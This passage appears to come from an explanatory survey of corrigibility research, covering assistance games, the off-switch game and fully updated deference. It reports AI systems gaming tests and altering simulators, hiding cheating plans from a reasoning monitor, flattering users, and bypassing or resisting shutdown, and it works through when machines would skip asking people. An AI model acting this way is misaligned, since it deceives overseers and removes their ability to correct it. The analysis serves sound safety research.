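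Stopping partway would also have worked for the recommendation service. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general version of this, Goldilocks' Law, which says that even a crude objective can do some good if the system pursuing it is limited enough. Developers already apply this idea when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself, but they give up some capability.

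Marklund and colleagues also explain why designers can't fix every flaw in an objective beforehand. They imagine a superintelligent coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who thought of either trick could rule it out, but there are too many possible tricks to list.

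They support this with a lower limit on how much information a safe objective must contain. In their simplest model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and knowing whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about the others. The agent can reach only some of the outcomes, and the designer doesn't know which. The minimum number of bits is *D*/*p*, where *p* is the chance that the agent can reach a given outcome and *D* measures how much safer the agent's choices must be than picking a reachable outcome at random. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, the agent must choose a safe one at least half the time, and *p* is one in a billion. *D* is then about 2.3 bits, so the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes.

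AI developers could easily supply that much. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent by supposing that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes. How impractical a safe objective would be therefore depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured. Their theorems also cover only objectives specified once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect continually updating the objective to work better, but leave open when it would be enough to avert catastrophe.

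### Correcting language models

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard test results were good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. It began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release.

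This example supports LeCun. Anyone could see the flattery by reading the answers, and OpenAI was willing to go back to the old model, which was still available, though it couldn't undo any bad advice people had already followed. But users' approval had helped cause the problem, when it might have been expected to warn the company of it. People liked being flattered, so the company's measurements improved as the model got worse. A slower drift in the same direction could have lasted much longer.

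Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that in September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

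A correction can also hide the fault it was meant to remove. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, studied this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat, for example by making a program stop before all the tests had run. Its written reasoning often contained the plan in plain terms, so a second model that read the reasoning could detect the cheating.

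Baker and colleagues tried the obvious correction, which was to penalise the model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong optimisation pressure, the model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but still cheated at a significant rate. They therefore advise developers against putting such pressure on written reasoning.

The penalty made the remaining cheating harder to see. The researchers knew about it only because they could also detect cheating without the written reasoning. Engineers who checked only that reasoning would have seen an improvement and might well have kept the penalty.

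## Is uncertainty about the objective just a more complicated fixed objective?

Engineers who replace a faulty objective still have to choose the new one. Russell would instead have the machine learn what people want, which he presents as a break with the standard model. Some critics disagree, arguing that "Maximise this person's utility, whatever it is" is also an instruction that somebody writes in advance and the machine never revises.

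Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, seem to agree in the paper that introduced assistance games. They write that the robot "always has the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", yet end by advising people "not to put a specific purpose into the machine at all". These statements look inconsistent, and the mathematics at first seems to support the critics.

### Rewriting the game for one player

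An assistance game has two players, but one can rewrite it as a single-agent problem called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state and assigns probabilities to the part it can't see. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a room that is either dirty or clean, and its owner may like, tolerate or hate noise. If her attitude counts as a hidden part of the state, there are 2 × 3 = 6 states, and a single fixed table can list the reward for every action in each one. When the owner covers her ears, the robot learns something about which state it is in, just as it might by finding dust under the bed.

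*AssistanceZero* cites a proof that if the human's way of acting is fixed, finding the robot's best policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved a related result that lets the human adapt too. They imagine a coordinator who decides in advance how both players will respond to whatever they see, and who therefore faces a POMDP alone. Russell still describes the games this way. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which he co-wrote with Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the two players one common reward function and lets only the human see a hidden state of the world.

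*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) extends this rewriting to any process, sensible or not, by which a machine might learn its reward function. After each possible history of actions and observations, the process assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions. Each history can then be given a single score, which is the average of the candidates' scores for it, weighted by those probabilities. These scores make up one fixed reward function, and a machine that maximises it behaves exactly like the machine that is learning.

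The critics are right that a description with a fixed objective always exists. But because one exists for every learning process, including ones that lead to very different behaviour, its existence can't show that learning makes no difference. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the combined reward function doesn't show whether the machine could manipulate the learning process behind it.

### When uncertainty changes nothing

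Uncertainty about the objective makes no difference to what a robot does when the robot has no way of reducing it. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −8 to the robot's owner, with equal probability. The expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot acts. A second robot, certain that the action is worth exactly 1, does the same.

The same is true of longer plans. One can calculate a plan's expected total reward under each possible reward function and then average the totals, or average the reward functions first and calculate one total. Both methods give the same answer, so both robots rank every plan in the same order.

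*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) concedes that an agent in an MDP can ignore uncertainty about its reward function and use the average, and calls this well known. It adds that this assumes the agent cannot learn more about its reward.

The paperclips-and-staples game, in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, shows what happens when learning stops. Suppose the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3. A robot that starts with every value of θ equally likely and sees her make two staples infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6. It can then make 90 staples, worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average, or 50 of each item, worth 50, so it makes the staples. Since it will act alone from then on, it behaves like a robot told that θ is exactly 1/6.

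Michael Cohen drew a general lesson from this in a forum post, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. An agent could be uncertain among a vast number of utility functions and still act on their average, if it expected no future observation to change its beliefs. Cohen therefore advised anyone whose safety idea relied on uncertainty to think about how much the agent expects to learn. He added that expected learning goes to zero over time, so any caution that depends on it is temporary. This is the source of the worry about fully updated deference.

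### When asking is worth the trouble

Suppose the robot can ask its owner about the action before taking it, and she answers truthfully. Asking reduces the payoff by 1 because it takes time and interrupts her. The robot then takes the action if it is good, earning 10, and otherwise does nothing, earning 0. The expected value of asking is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4.

| What the robot does | Value if it is unsure between +10 and −8 | Value if it is certain of +1 |
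|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Acts at once | 1 | 1 |
| Asks first | 4 | 0 |

The uncertain robot asks, but the certain robot never would, because it expects to hear "yes" and would give up 1 to gain 1. Replacing the two possible values with their average now changes what the robot does, because the average leaves out the possibility of a bad outcome that a question could prevent.

This is an example of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) states it as the result that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. The agent can always ignore the evidence, so at worst it gains nothing. One condition is that the agent's choices must not affect how likely the facts in question are. *The Off-Switch Game* applies similar reasoning to a person's decision to switch a robot off, which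 can also be evidence to the robot that its plan was bad.

Uncertainty can change behaviour even when there is nobody to ask yet. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), studies games in which the agent learns about the true reward function only at a later time. The best policy trades off the reward the agent expects against its ability to serve a range of possible reward functions. For example, suppose a robot has enough wood for one piece of furniture, and its owner will say tomorrow whether she wants a table or a bookcase. The right piece is worth 10 to her and the wrong one nothing. If the robot starts sawing now, it can expect 5. If waiting reduces the value by 1, it can expect 9 by waiting. A robot that had replaced her possible wishes with their average would value either piece at 5, so it would start now.

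A critic can still describe a robot that asks or waits as maximizing a fixed reward function. But that function has to include what the owner might want, and the robot's actions still depend on her answer. That dependence is what matters to Russell, and the new description preserves it, at least while the robot has something left to learn.

### A fixed rule and a fixed answer

The two statements by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are consistent if "fixed" has two senses. A designer can fix the rule for finding the objective or fix the objective's content. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) discusses Nick Bostrom's example of the first, a machine told to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. The instruction never changes, but what the machine tries to do depends on its best guess about the contents. In Bostrom's words, learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal".

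Petersen, a philosopher, gives a reason why any learner must have something fixed in the first sense. To learn a goal, a system has to adjust it according to some measure of success. That measure is then the system's real final goal, and the goal it adjusted was only a means to it. The same applies to people. Dickens's Scrooge could be described as giving up hoarding money for spreading good cheer, or as having always wanted to be happy and been wrong about how. Petersen accepts either description as learning a value, because Scrooge ends up with a more exact version of a goal that had been vague.

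Russell's complaint was about a "fixed, known objective". In an assistance game, the objective is fixed, because the human's preferences define success throughout, but the machine is uncertain what those preferences are. The simple form of the objection is therefore accurate, and it would be fair to correct Russell's supporters when they say that such a machine has no fixed objective. But it is a weak criticism, because it doesn't show that the machine will behave like the coffee robot.

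Keeping the objective fixed also prevents the machine from choosing it. Armstrong and colleagues compare several versions of the envelope that holds the machine's objective. A machine that must follow the instructions written in it an hour ago can only try to find out what they were, but one that must follow whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own instructions and put them inside.

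They also tested a simulated agent choosing between two careers. If it asks a parent, only the career the parent names earns a reward, which is 10 for banker and 1 for doctor. Until it asks, each career counts for half its reward. Each step costs 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". An agent that asks the nearer parent and then becomes a doctor scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. An agent that becomes a banker without asking scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under its own objective. The agents learned not to ask, although this earned them −0.1 under the objective their parents would have given them.

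These agents were uncertain about their objective and had somebody to ask, but this did not make them cautious, because the answer created the objective. In an assistance game, the human's preferences are settled before the robot acts, and her answers are only evidence about them. A robot that already knew both parents would say "doctor" would conclude that it should be a doctor, and would gain nothing by avoiding the question. As long as it can't change the preferences, it can't choose an easier objective.

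### Who gets the rule right?

Armstrong and colleagues warn that designers must work out a great deal rigorously in advance to build a learning process the machine cannot manipulate. If people can modify the process while the machine is running, the machine can almost certainly steer it. Even a rule as simple as "ask a parent" may require designers to define "ask" and "parent" in terms the machine can use.

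A stronger form of the objection starts from the fact that someone has to supply the robot's prior over what people might want and a rule that links behaviour to preferences. This rule, which statisticians call the likelihood, gives the probability that a person would act in a certain way if she wanted a certain thing. The robot uses both the prior and the likelihood to interpret everything it sees, and in the standard version of the game it takes them as given.

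Small changes to the prior can reverse the result of the asking example. Suppose the designer makes the robot 99% sure that the action is worth +10. Acting at once is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 8 = 9.82, while asking is worth 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9, so the robot doesn't ask. With these payoffs, it asks only if it is less than 87.5% sure. If the prior gives the bad possibility zero probability, no answer will change its belief.

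The likelihood matters as much. Suppose the chances are equal again, and the owner shouts "no" before the robot has asked anything. If the designer assumed that she is right 90% of the time, the chance that the action is good drops to 10%. Its expected value is then 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 8 = −6.2, and the robot stops. If the designer assumed that her shouts are no better than a coin toss, the value stays at +1 and the robot carries on. The robot couldn't discover a mistake about her reliability by counting her answers to many such questions, because if half the actions are good, it will hear "no" half the time however reliable she is.

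In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) explained why Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, doubted Russell's approach. Russell had hoped to avoid anyone having to write a person's preferences into a machine and get them right first time. Alexander wrote that "we've kicked the can up a meta-level", because someone must write the rules for working out those preferences and get *them* right first time. Petersen makes the same criticism of one of Bostrom's designs, in which the machine weighs many possible utility functions. He thinks it pushes much of the problem back a step, to specifying the standard by which the machine judges those functions.

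Russell replied that this objection misses the point. He compared asking someone to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number with writing an algorithm for square roots and proving it correct. If the algorithm only moves the problem up a level, he said, then computer science has never made any progress.

A short rule can replace a long list of answers. One way to find the square root of 2 is to start with a guess of 1, divide 2 by the guess, and average the result with the guess. This gives 1.5. Repeating the step gives about 1.4167 and then 1.4142, which is correct to four decimal places. The same rule works for every positive number, from any positive starting guess, so nobody needs to write out a table of square roots. Similarly, a rule for learning preferences could be much shorter than a list of everything people want, and could serve people its designer had never met.

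Yudkowsky largely accepted this. He agreed that learning preferences is progress over writing them in by hand, and that a rule for learning them all is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he objected that nobody knows such a rule, and he expected any version stated in English to be either too vague to mean anything or fatal if a machine followed it. He added that learning the objective through a rule does nothing to make a machine accept shutdown if the rule is wrong.

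Russell's analogy supports the claim that moving up a level can be progress, but it assumes that the proof exists. Anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself. There is no similar way to check a machine's conclusions about someone's preferences, because she may not be able to state them herself, and the machine has to use the likelihood to interpret her approval too. Alexander asks whether an afternoon spent writing and deleting drafts, with some cursing at the keyboard, shows that he likes to write and delete drafts. To prove a learning rule correct, someone would have to specify the right answer to such questions.

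### What uncertainty leaves unsolved

Rohin Shah, who took his doctorate at Russell's centre in Berkeley, described the difficulty more exactly in a comment on Cohen's post. He doesn't find fully updated deference a compelling objection. His "real rejection" of relying on uncertainty in a superintelligent machine is that it seems hard to write a prior that is guaranteed to include the truth, and to interpret observations correctly as evidence about what people want. He calls the likelihood arbitrary because it is not a fact about the world that the machine could look up.

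An example from London and Mohseni shows how easily a prior can leave out the truth. An arborist and a baker both claim a rare wild orange, and at first each thinks anything the other gains is their own loss. Then they discover that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. A robot uncertain only about how large a share each wanted could have watched them argue all day without finding the best division.

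London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, an agent can expect to gain by drawing finer distinctions of this kind among its options before it acts. This suggests that a machine could have a reason to look beyond its original list of possibilities. But their theorem is about an agent refining its own values, and it assumes the agent can find new distinctions. It doesn't show how to build a machine that finds the distinctions that matter to somebody else.

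Cohen agreed with Shah that the likelihood was a problem but wasn't convinced that it was prohibitively hard. He thought designers would have to make sure that the machine couldn't game the likelihood, and that it understood people's preferences well by the time it stopped learning much. Shah replied that the machine doesn't need to find the best policy. A household robot that doesn't find the ideal cleaning schedule can still be fine if it cleans fairly regularly. Shah's point helps Russell, because a learning rule with small errors may still be far more useful than any objective people could write by hand.

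The stronger objection is partly right, because the prior and the likelihood are themselves fixed and the machine treats them as the whole truth, which is what Russell criticises in the standard model. More observations will correct a poor estimate of what someone wants, but they may not correct a prior that gives no probability to what she actually wants, or a likelihood that wrongly relates her behaviour to what she wants. Shah thought that if both were right, it would be fine for the machine to maximise expected utility even if it then prevented people from shutting it down, and he called such a machine "aligned but not corrigible". But people would most need to be able to shut it down if the prior or the likelihood were wrong.

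## When would a machine uncertain of our preferences let us switch it off?

Russell's main argument that an uncertain machine would let people switch it off comes from a small model called the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, proposed it in 2016 to examine Alan Turing's suggestion, made in a 1951 radio talk, that people might control intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". They proved that a machine unsure of what a person wants does best to leave her able to switch it off, provided she uses the switch rationally. The proof is only a few lines long, and most of the objections are to its assumptions.

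### Three moves and a theorem

A robot is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel for its owner. The action has some value to her, positive or negative. She can judge it when asked but cannot write her preferences down for the robot, so the robot has only probabilities for what the action is worth to her. The robot aims to get her as much value as possible, and it moves first. It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

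Assume for now that she always allows good actions and stops bad ones. Let *G* be the chance that the action is good multiplied by its average value when it is good, and let *L* be the chance that it is bad multiplied by the average harm when it is bad. Acting at once is worth *G* − *L*, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth *G*, because she stops the bad actions. Waiting therefore beats acting by *L* and switching off by *G*. Neither number can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better than both if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

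In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells Russell's example from *Human Compatible*. Rob, a digital assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. She has a 60% chance of liking it, with an average value of 30, so the expected gain *G* is 0.6 × 30 = 18. She has a 40% chance of not liking it, with an average harm of 20, so the expected loss *L* is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Booking the hotel is therefore worth *G* − *L* = 10, and asking her first is worth *G* = 18.

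The theorem holds even if Rob is nearly sure. If the value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but now gains only 0.5, and the gain approaches zero as Rob becomes certain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to Good's theorem about free evidence, because Rob learns from Alice's decision whether the hotel is good for her, whereas it would learn nothing from a power cut. If lightning had a 50% chance of shutting Rob down before it booked the first hotel, waiting through the storm would be worth 5 instead of 10, so Rob would have a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from Alice. The coffee robot treats being switched off by its owner like being struck by lightning, as a hazard with a given probability.

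A robot that is certain of its objective neither gains nor loses by letting a faultless person decide whether to switch it off, because she will make the same choice it would have made. Any chance that she will make a mistake therefore gives it a reason to bypass her.

### People who make mistakes

A machine should not defer to everyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has fairly good information about what it is supposed to do and a toddler could hardly tell whether something was wrong.

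Most people are more reliable than that without being faultless. To model them, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person errs mainly when little is at stake. The chance that she allows an action of value *U* is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 10, she accepts a hotel worth 5 about 62% of the time and one worth 40 about 98% of the time. They also assume that the robot's beliefs about the value follow a bell curve. Waiting then beats the robot's best alternative by

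variance × average slope − |mean| × chance that she overrules the robot.

The slope is how quickly her chance of approving rises as the action gets better. For example, a robot's estimate might have a mean of 10 and a variance of 400. With a fairly reliable person, the slope might average 0.0126 and she might overrule the robot 37% of the time. Waiting is better by 400 × 0.0126 − 10 × 0.37, or about 1.3. With a more erratic person, the figures might be 0.0078 and 42%, which gives about −1.1, so the robot acts without asking.

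In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) found a simpler and more general version that needs neither the bell curve nor the formula for mistakes. A person with only two options can go wrong only by picking the worse one. The robot's choice therefore depends on just five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the chance that she decides correctly in each case. Their result implies that waiting beats acting when the harm her correct refusals prevent exceeds the benefit her mistaken ones lose.

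If Alice misjudges the first hotel with probability *m*, whether it is good or bad, her correct refusals prevent a loss of 8 × (1 − *m*) and her mistaken ones forgo a gain of 18 × *m*. These are equal when *m* is 8/26, so Rob should ask her as long as she is wrong less than about 31% of the time.

Alice's mistaken approvals don't give Rob a reason to bypass her. If she approves a hotel she will hate, she ends up where she would have been if Rob had booked it without asking. But such a machine does have a reason to bypass someone who too often stops it from doing something good, and a nervous supervisor of a powerful new system might well do that.

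Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine is hard to correct, but that making it underconfident makes it ineffective. They considered a company that sells robots to customers it has never met, where each robot gets a rough indication of what its customer wants. If the company makes its robots trust this indication less than they should, they become more willing to wait for approval, but beyond a certain point they also become less useful. The loss is greater when a robot has many possible actions, because it must choose one to propose before anyone can approve it.

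### When the machine may misread the answer

Neth points out that even if Alice never misjudged a hotel, Rob might get her preferences wrong. It might mishear her over a bad connection, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or giving a misleading answer for strategic reasons. Suppose the answer Rob receives is wrong with probability *e*. For the hotel worth between −10 and 90, asking is then worth 0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 − 0.1 × *e* × 5, or 40.5 − 41*e*. Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob books without asking if *e* exceeds about 1.2%.

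| | Hotel worth −40 to 60 | Hotel worth −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 10 | 40 |
| Ask, if answers are always right | 18 | 40.5 |
| Ask, if 2% of answers are wrong | 17.5 | 39.7 |
| Ask, if 10% of answers are wrong | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| Error rate above which Rob books without asking | 31% | 1.2% |

The two hotels differ only in how confident Rob is at the start. Neth observes that making Rob even more confident can produce a similar case for any error rate above zero.

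This example also shows that learning from Alice is different from deferring to her. If 2% of answers are wrong and Rob hears "no", it should still expect the second hotel to be worth about 2.8 to Alice, because it was so sure beforehand that she would like it. If Rob is free to choose after hearing her, it will book the hotel whatever she says. Good's theorem still holds, since listening does Rob no harm, but it doesn't guarantee that Rob will obey her.

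One reply is that Rob is behaving sensibly, since someone who knows a friend's tastes well might also discount a single garbled "no". Neth accepts this when Rob's prior is reasonable, but a strange prior can make the same reasoning look terrible. Designers would still have to get the prior right in advance, as Scott Alexander's criticism implied. Neth applies this to another of Russell's examples, in which a machine finds a way to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in its plan and slightly doubts that it would understand our answer, it goes ahead without asking.

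A better reply in some cases is that the 1.2% threshold depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Neth's calculation assumes that Rob is as likely to get a wrong answer about a hotel Alice would love as about one she would barely notice. If her mistakes instead follow Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formula, they happen mainly when little is at stake, and Rob keeps asking as long as she is wrong less than about 8% of the time. Rob could also ask more than once. If each answer has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the majority of three answers is wrong about 0.12% of the time, and asking is again worth more than booking, as long as asking the extra questions has almost no downside.

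But repetition only helps with random errors, such as those caused by a bad connection. If Alice is deceiving herself about what she wants, she will probably give the same wrong answer three times.

### Would a machine value the answer?

Neth also questions whether machines will value learning at all. Good's theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will respond to evidence by conditionalizing, which means updating its probabilities to what they were given that evidence. Designers might prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but such a machine can have a reason to avoid evidence, because evidence is sometimes misleading. A machine that uses ranges of probabilities because it lacks the data for exact ones can also have a reason to avoid evidence.

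Even a machine that maximises expected utility may not meet the second condition. Exact conditionalization is so demanding that real machines will probably only approximate it, and an advanced machine would know that its calculations could go wrong. If Rob thinks there is a 2% chance that it will draw the opposite conclusion from whatever Alice says, the calculation is the same as when it might mishear her, so it does better not to ask about the second hotel.

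This objection has less force against the original game than it seems. If Alice never errs and her decision takes effect automatically, waiting gives her the value of the hotel when that is positive and 0 when it isn't. No other move does better, whatever the hotel turns out to be worth. A machine that cares mainly about the worst case should therefore wait too, and it doesn't have to update its beliefs correctly, because Alice decides. Neth notes that his objection depends on whether Alice's choice takes effect automatically or Rob hears it and then chooses for itself. An AI agent that receives "no" as a line of text usually still chooses what to do next.

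In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon offer some evidence that a machine does not need perfect calculations to have a reason to defer. In their version of the game, a person first sends the machine a set of her preferences. The machine uses these to estimate her utility, then acts, does nothing or defers. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with a different utility function and 30 preferences that included some mistakes. A machine that computed only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three methods that kept track of uncertainty, some more roughly than others, led to broadly similar decisions. The simulations did not test a machine that is uncertain whether its own updating is reliable.

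In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same researchers replied to a list of criticisms very close to Neth's. They argue that a person has no incentive to lie to a machine whose only aim is to serve her, although they expect this could change when several people and machines are involved. For example, Alice might exaggerate her dislike of a hotel if Rob were also booking for a colleague who preferred it. They answer the worry about imperfect access to preferences by building human error into their model from the start. But they find that when the machine is uncertain and the person makes errors, deferring is best in some cases and not in others, as Neth had said. They also accept that it is still an open problem how a machine should keep updating its beliefs, and whether it might decide not to.

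### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the robot has no relevant information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Russell co-wrote the paper, so this limit on his theorem comes partly from him.

They imagine someone who asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoff is 0 if the code doesn't run, and otherwise it is as follows.

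| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, she has to decide without knowing which version its code is for. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The overall average is 1. They can do better if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code. She can then infer from being asked that the code is for version 2.0, and she approves it only if she has that version. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best plan, the assistant acts without permission half the time, even though she never makes a mistake and they both want the same thing.

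The assistant could solve this by telling her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if a machine can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. In this example, the average payoff would rise to 2, because she could approve the code in only the two cases where it works. But a powerful system might have observed far more than it could explain to a person.

Partial solutions can make the machine ask less often. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which adding one message to those the machine can send changes it from always asking to hardly ever asking. In another version of the file game, with three possible operating systems, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, it runs one kind of code without asking. Their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so she is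 better off but has less control.

More information never reduces the payoff that a person and a machine share, as long as both play the best possible strategy. But people don't always consider what a machine's question implies. A person who ignores the fact that the machine asked can end up worse off with more information, so a machine that serves her interests could have a reason to keep her less informed.

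By assumption, these machines bypass the person only when she can expect to benefit, and most people are happy for software to run small jobs without permission. But the results show that a machine can act in someone's interests without deferring to her, even under Russell's own assumptions. Someone who sees a machine bypass its supervisor may also be unable to tell whether it had a good reason. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that differences between what people and machines believe undermine the guarantee in both the original paper and their own, and they leave a solution for future work.

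### More than one machine

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied games in which two machines can each act or ask a person. In one case, two factory robots are unsure which of two materials to process, and neither robot's best choice depends on the other's. Both robots ask the person when they are unsure enough and the person is reliable enough, which resembles the result of the original game.

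The pattern changes if the robots might be in conflict, so that each one's best move depends on what the other does, as in rock-paper-scissors. For some combinations of beliefs, a robot became *less* inclined to ask as the person became more rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues found this by calculating the equilibria, the pairs of strategies in which neither robot would gain by changing only its own strategy. They call the result counterintuitive and warn that such behaviour is hard to predict.

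Dable-Heath and colleagues also modelled a machine that defends a computer network against an attacker. The machine might damage important equipment in the process, so people would want to be able to intervene. If the person advising it makes no mistakes and has seen the attacker's move, any relevant uncertainty about the payoffs gives the machine a reason to ask. If the person's answers are random, it never does better by asking than by acting alone. The researchers expect defenders with more possible actions or more attackers to defer less, because a person's advice would then be less informative. They also note that a machine that asks before every move is hardly autonomous, which would be a serious drawback in a fast attack.

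Even with a single machine, the original theorem assumes that the machine loses nothing by asking. Rob gains only 0.5 by asking about the second hotel, so any penalty above that makes booking without permission the better choice. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise a machine for asking. Companies that sell AI agents may find this advice hard to follow, because customers dislike interruptions.

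### Options a person cannot rank

The theorem also assumes that the person can always say which option is better. But suppose Alice cares about both price and location, and has no fixed view of how much each matters. One hotel scores 8 for price and 4 for location, and another scores 5 and 8. If she weighs the two equally, the second hotel wins by 6.5 to 6. If the next day she gives price a weight of 0.6 and location 0.4, the first wins by 6.4 to 6.2. Neither choice is a mistake, but her choices seem contradictory to Rob.

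In their second paper, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational person in this position looks error-prone to a machine if she has to pick one option every time. A machine that does not account for its own uncertainty will then always avoid her supervision. They argue that this is a flaw in how developers usually collect preferences for training language models, because people comparing two answers generally have to choose one and cannot call them incomparable.

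Their solution is to allow that reply and have the machine learn several utilities, such as one for price and one for location, without combining them into a single score. If the person is rational, no other option is then better than deferring. This restores much of the original theorem, but it doesn't guarantee that deferring is best, because the machine may be unable to rank deferring against acting. Benavoli and colleagues say that the machine then stays undecided and takes no action, which is a rule the designers must add.

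Benavoli and colleagues also propose a way to make a machine obey a shutdown instruction that doesn't depend on its uncertainty. They would rank compliance above everything else, so that the machine compares the value of tasks only among options that obey the instruction. A fixed bonus for complying would have the same weakness as LeCun's penalty for disabling the switch, since enough reward from other tasks could outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues admit that strict priorities can be unworkable. A machine that put "do not kill" above everything might refuse to drive a car, because driving always carries some risk of death. They think "shut down when told" is clearer, provided the system has a safe way to stop, such as a pilot who can take over from an autopilot.

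This proposal gives up part of what made Russell's idea attractive. He wanted a machine to accept correction because it understood that it might be wrong, but under this proposal it does so because somebody wrote a rule. Benavoli and colleagues have not yet worked out how to build such a ranking into a real system.

### What the theorem establishes

The original theorem covers the special case in which the person never refuses by mistake. With real people, who do make mistakes, a machine has a reason to wait if it expects their refusals to prevent more harm than their mistakes and the asking itself would cause. Uncertainty does make the machine more inclined to wait, as Russell claims. The coffee robot expects a refusal to prevent no harm, because it takes its objective to be complete and correct, while Rob expects that a refusal could prevent a good deal.

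Designers can use this by trying to make asking easy, answers clear and supervisors well informed, but it doesn't prove that machines built on Russell's principles will let people switch them off. Neth describes a dilemma in which strong assumptions give an interesting guarantee that may not apply to real machines, while weak assumptions apply to more machines but guarantee little. He still thinks his criticisms are compatible with the broad idea of teaching machines our preferences as we go along.

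The comparison also uses the machine's own estimates of how likely it is to do harm and how reliable the person is, so a machine that is wrongly confident about either may bypass someone who was right to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information in their game. If the machine could find out what she wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out, and only then decide whether to act.

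## Will the machine still accept correction once it has learned all it can?

Under the off-switch theorem, a machine has a reason to defer to a person only while the person's decision can teach it something, so that reason should weaken as the machine learns. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky and others wrote about problems in AI alignment, explains why this worries some of Russell's critics. A machine that defers in order to learn will stop deferring when it expects to learn nothing more. It may also resist shutdown long before then, so that it can finish learning.

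### The sixth option

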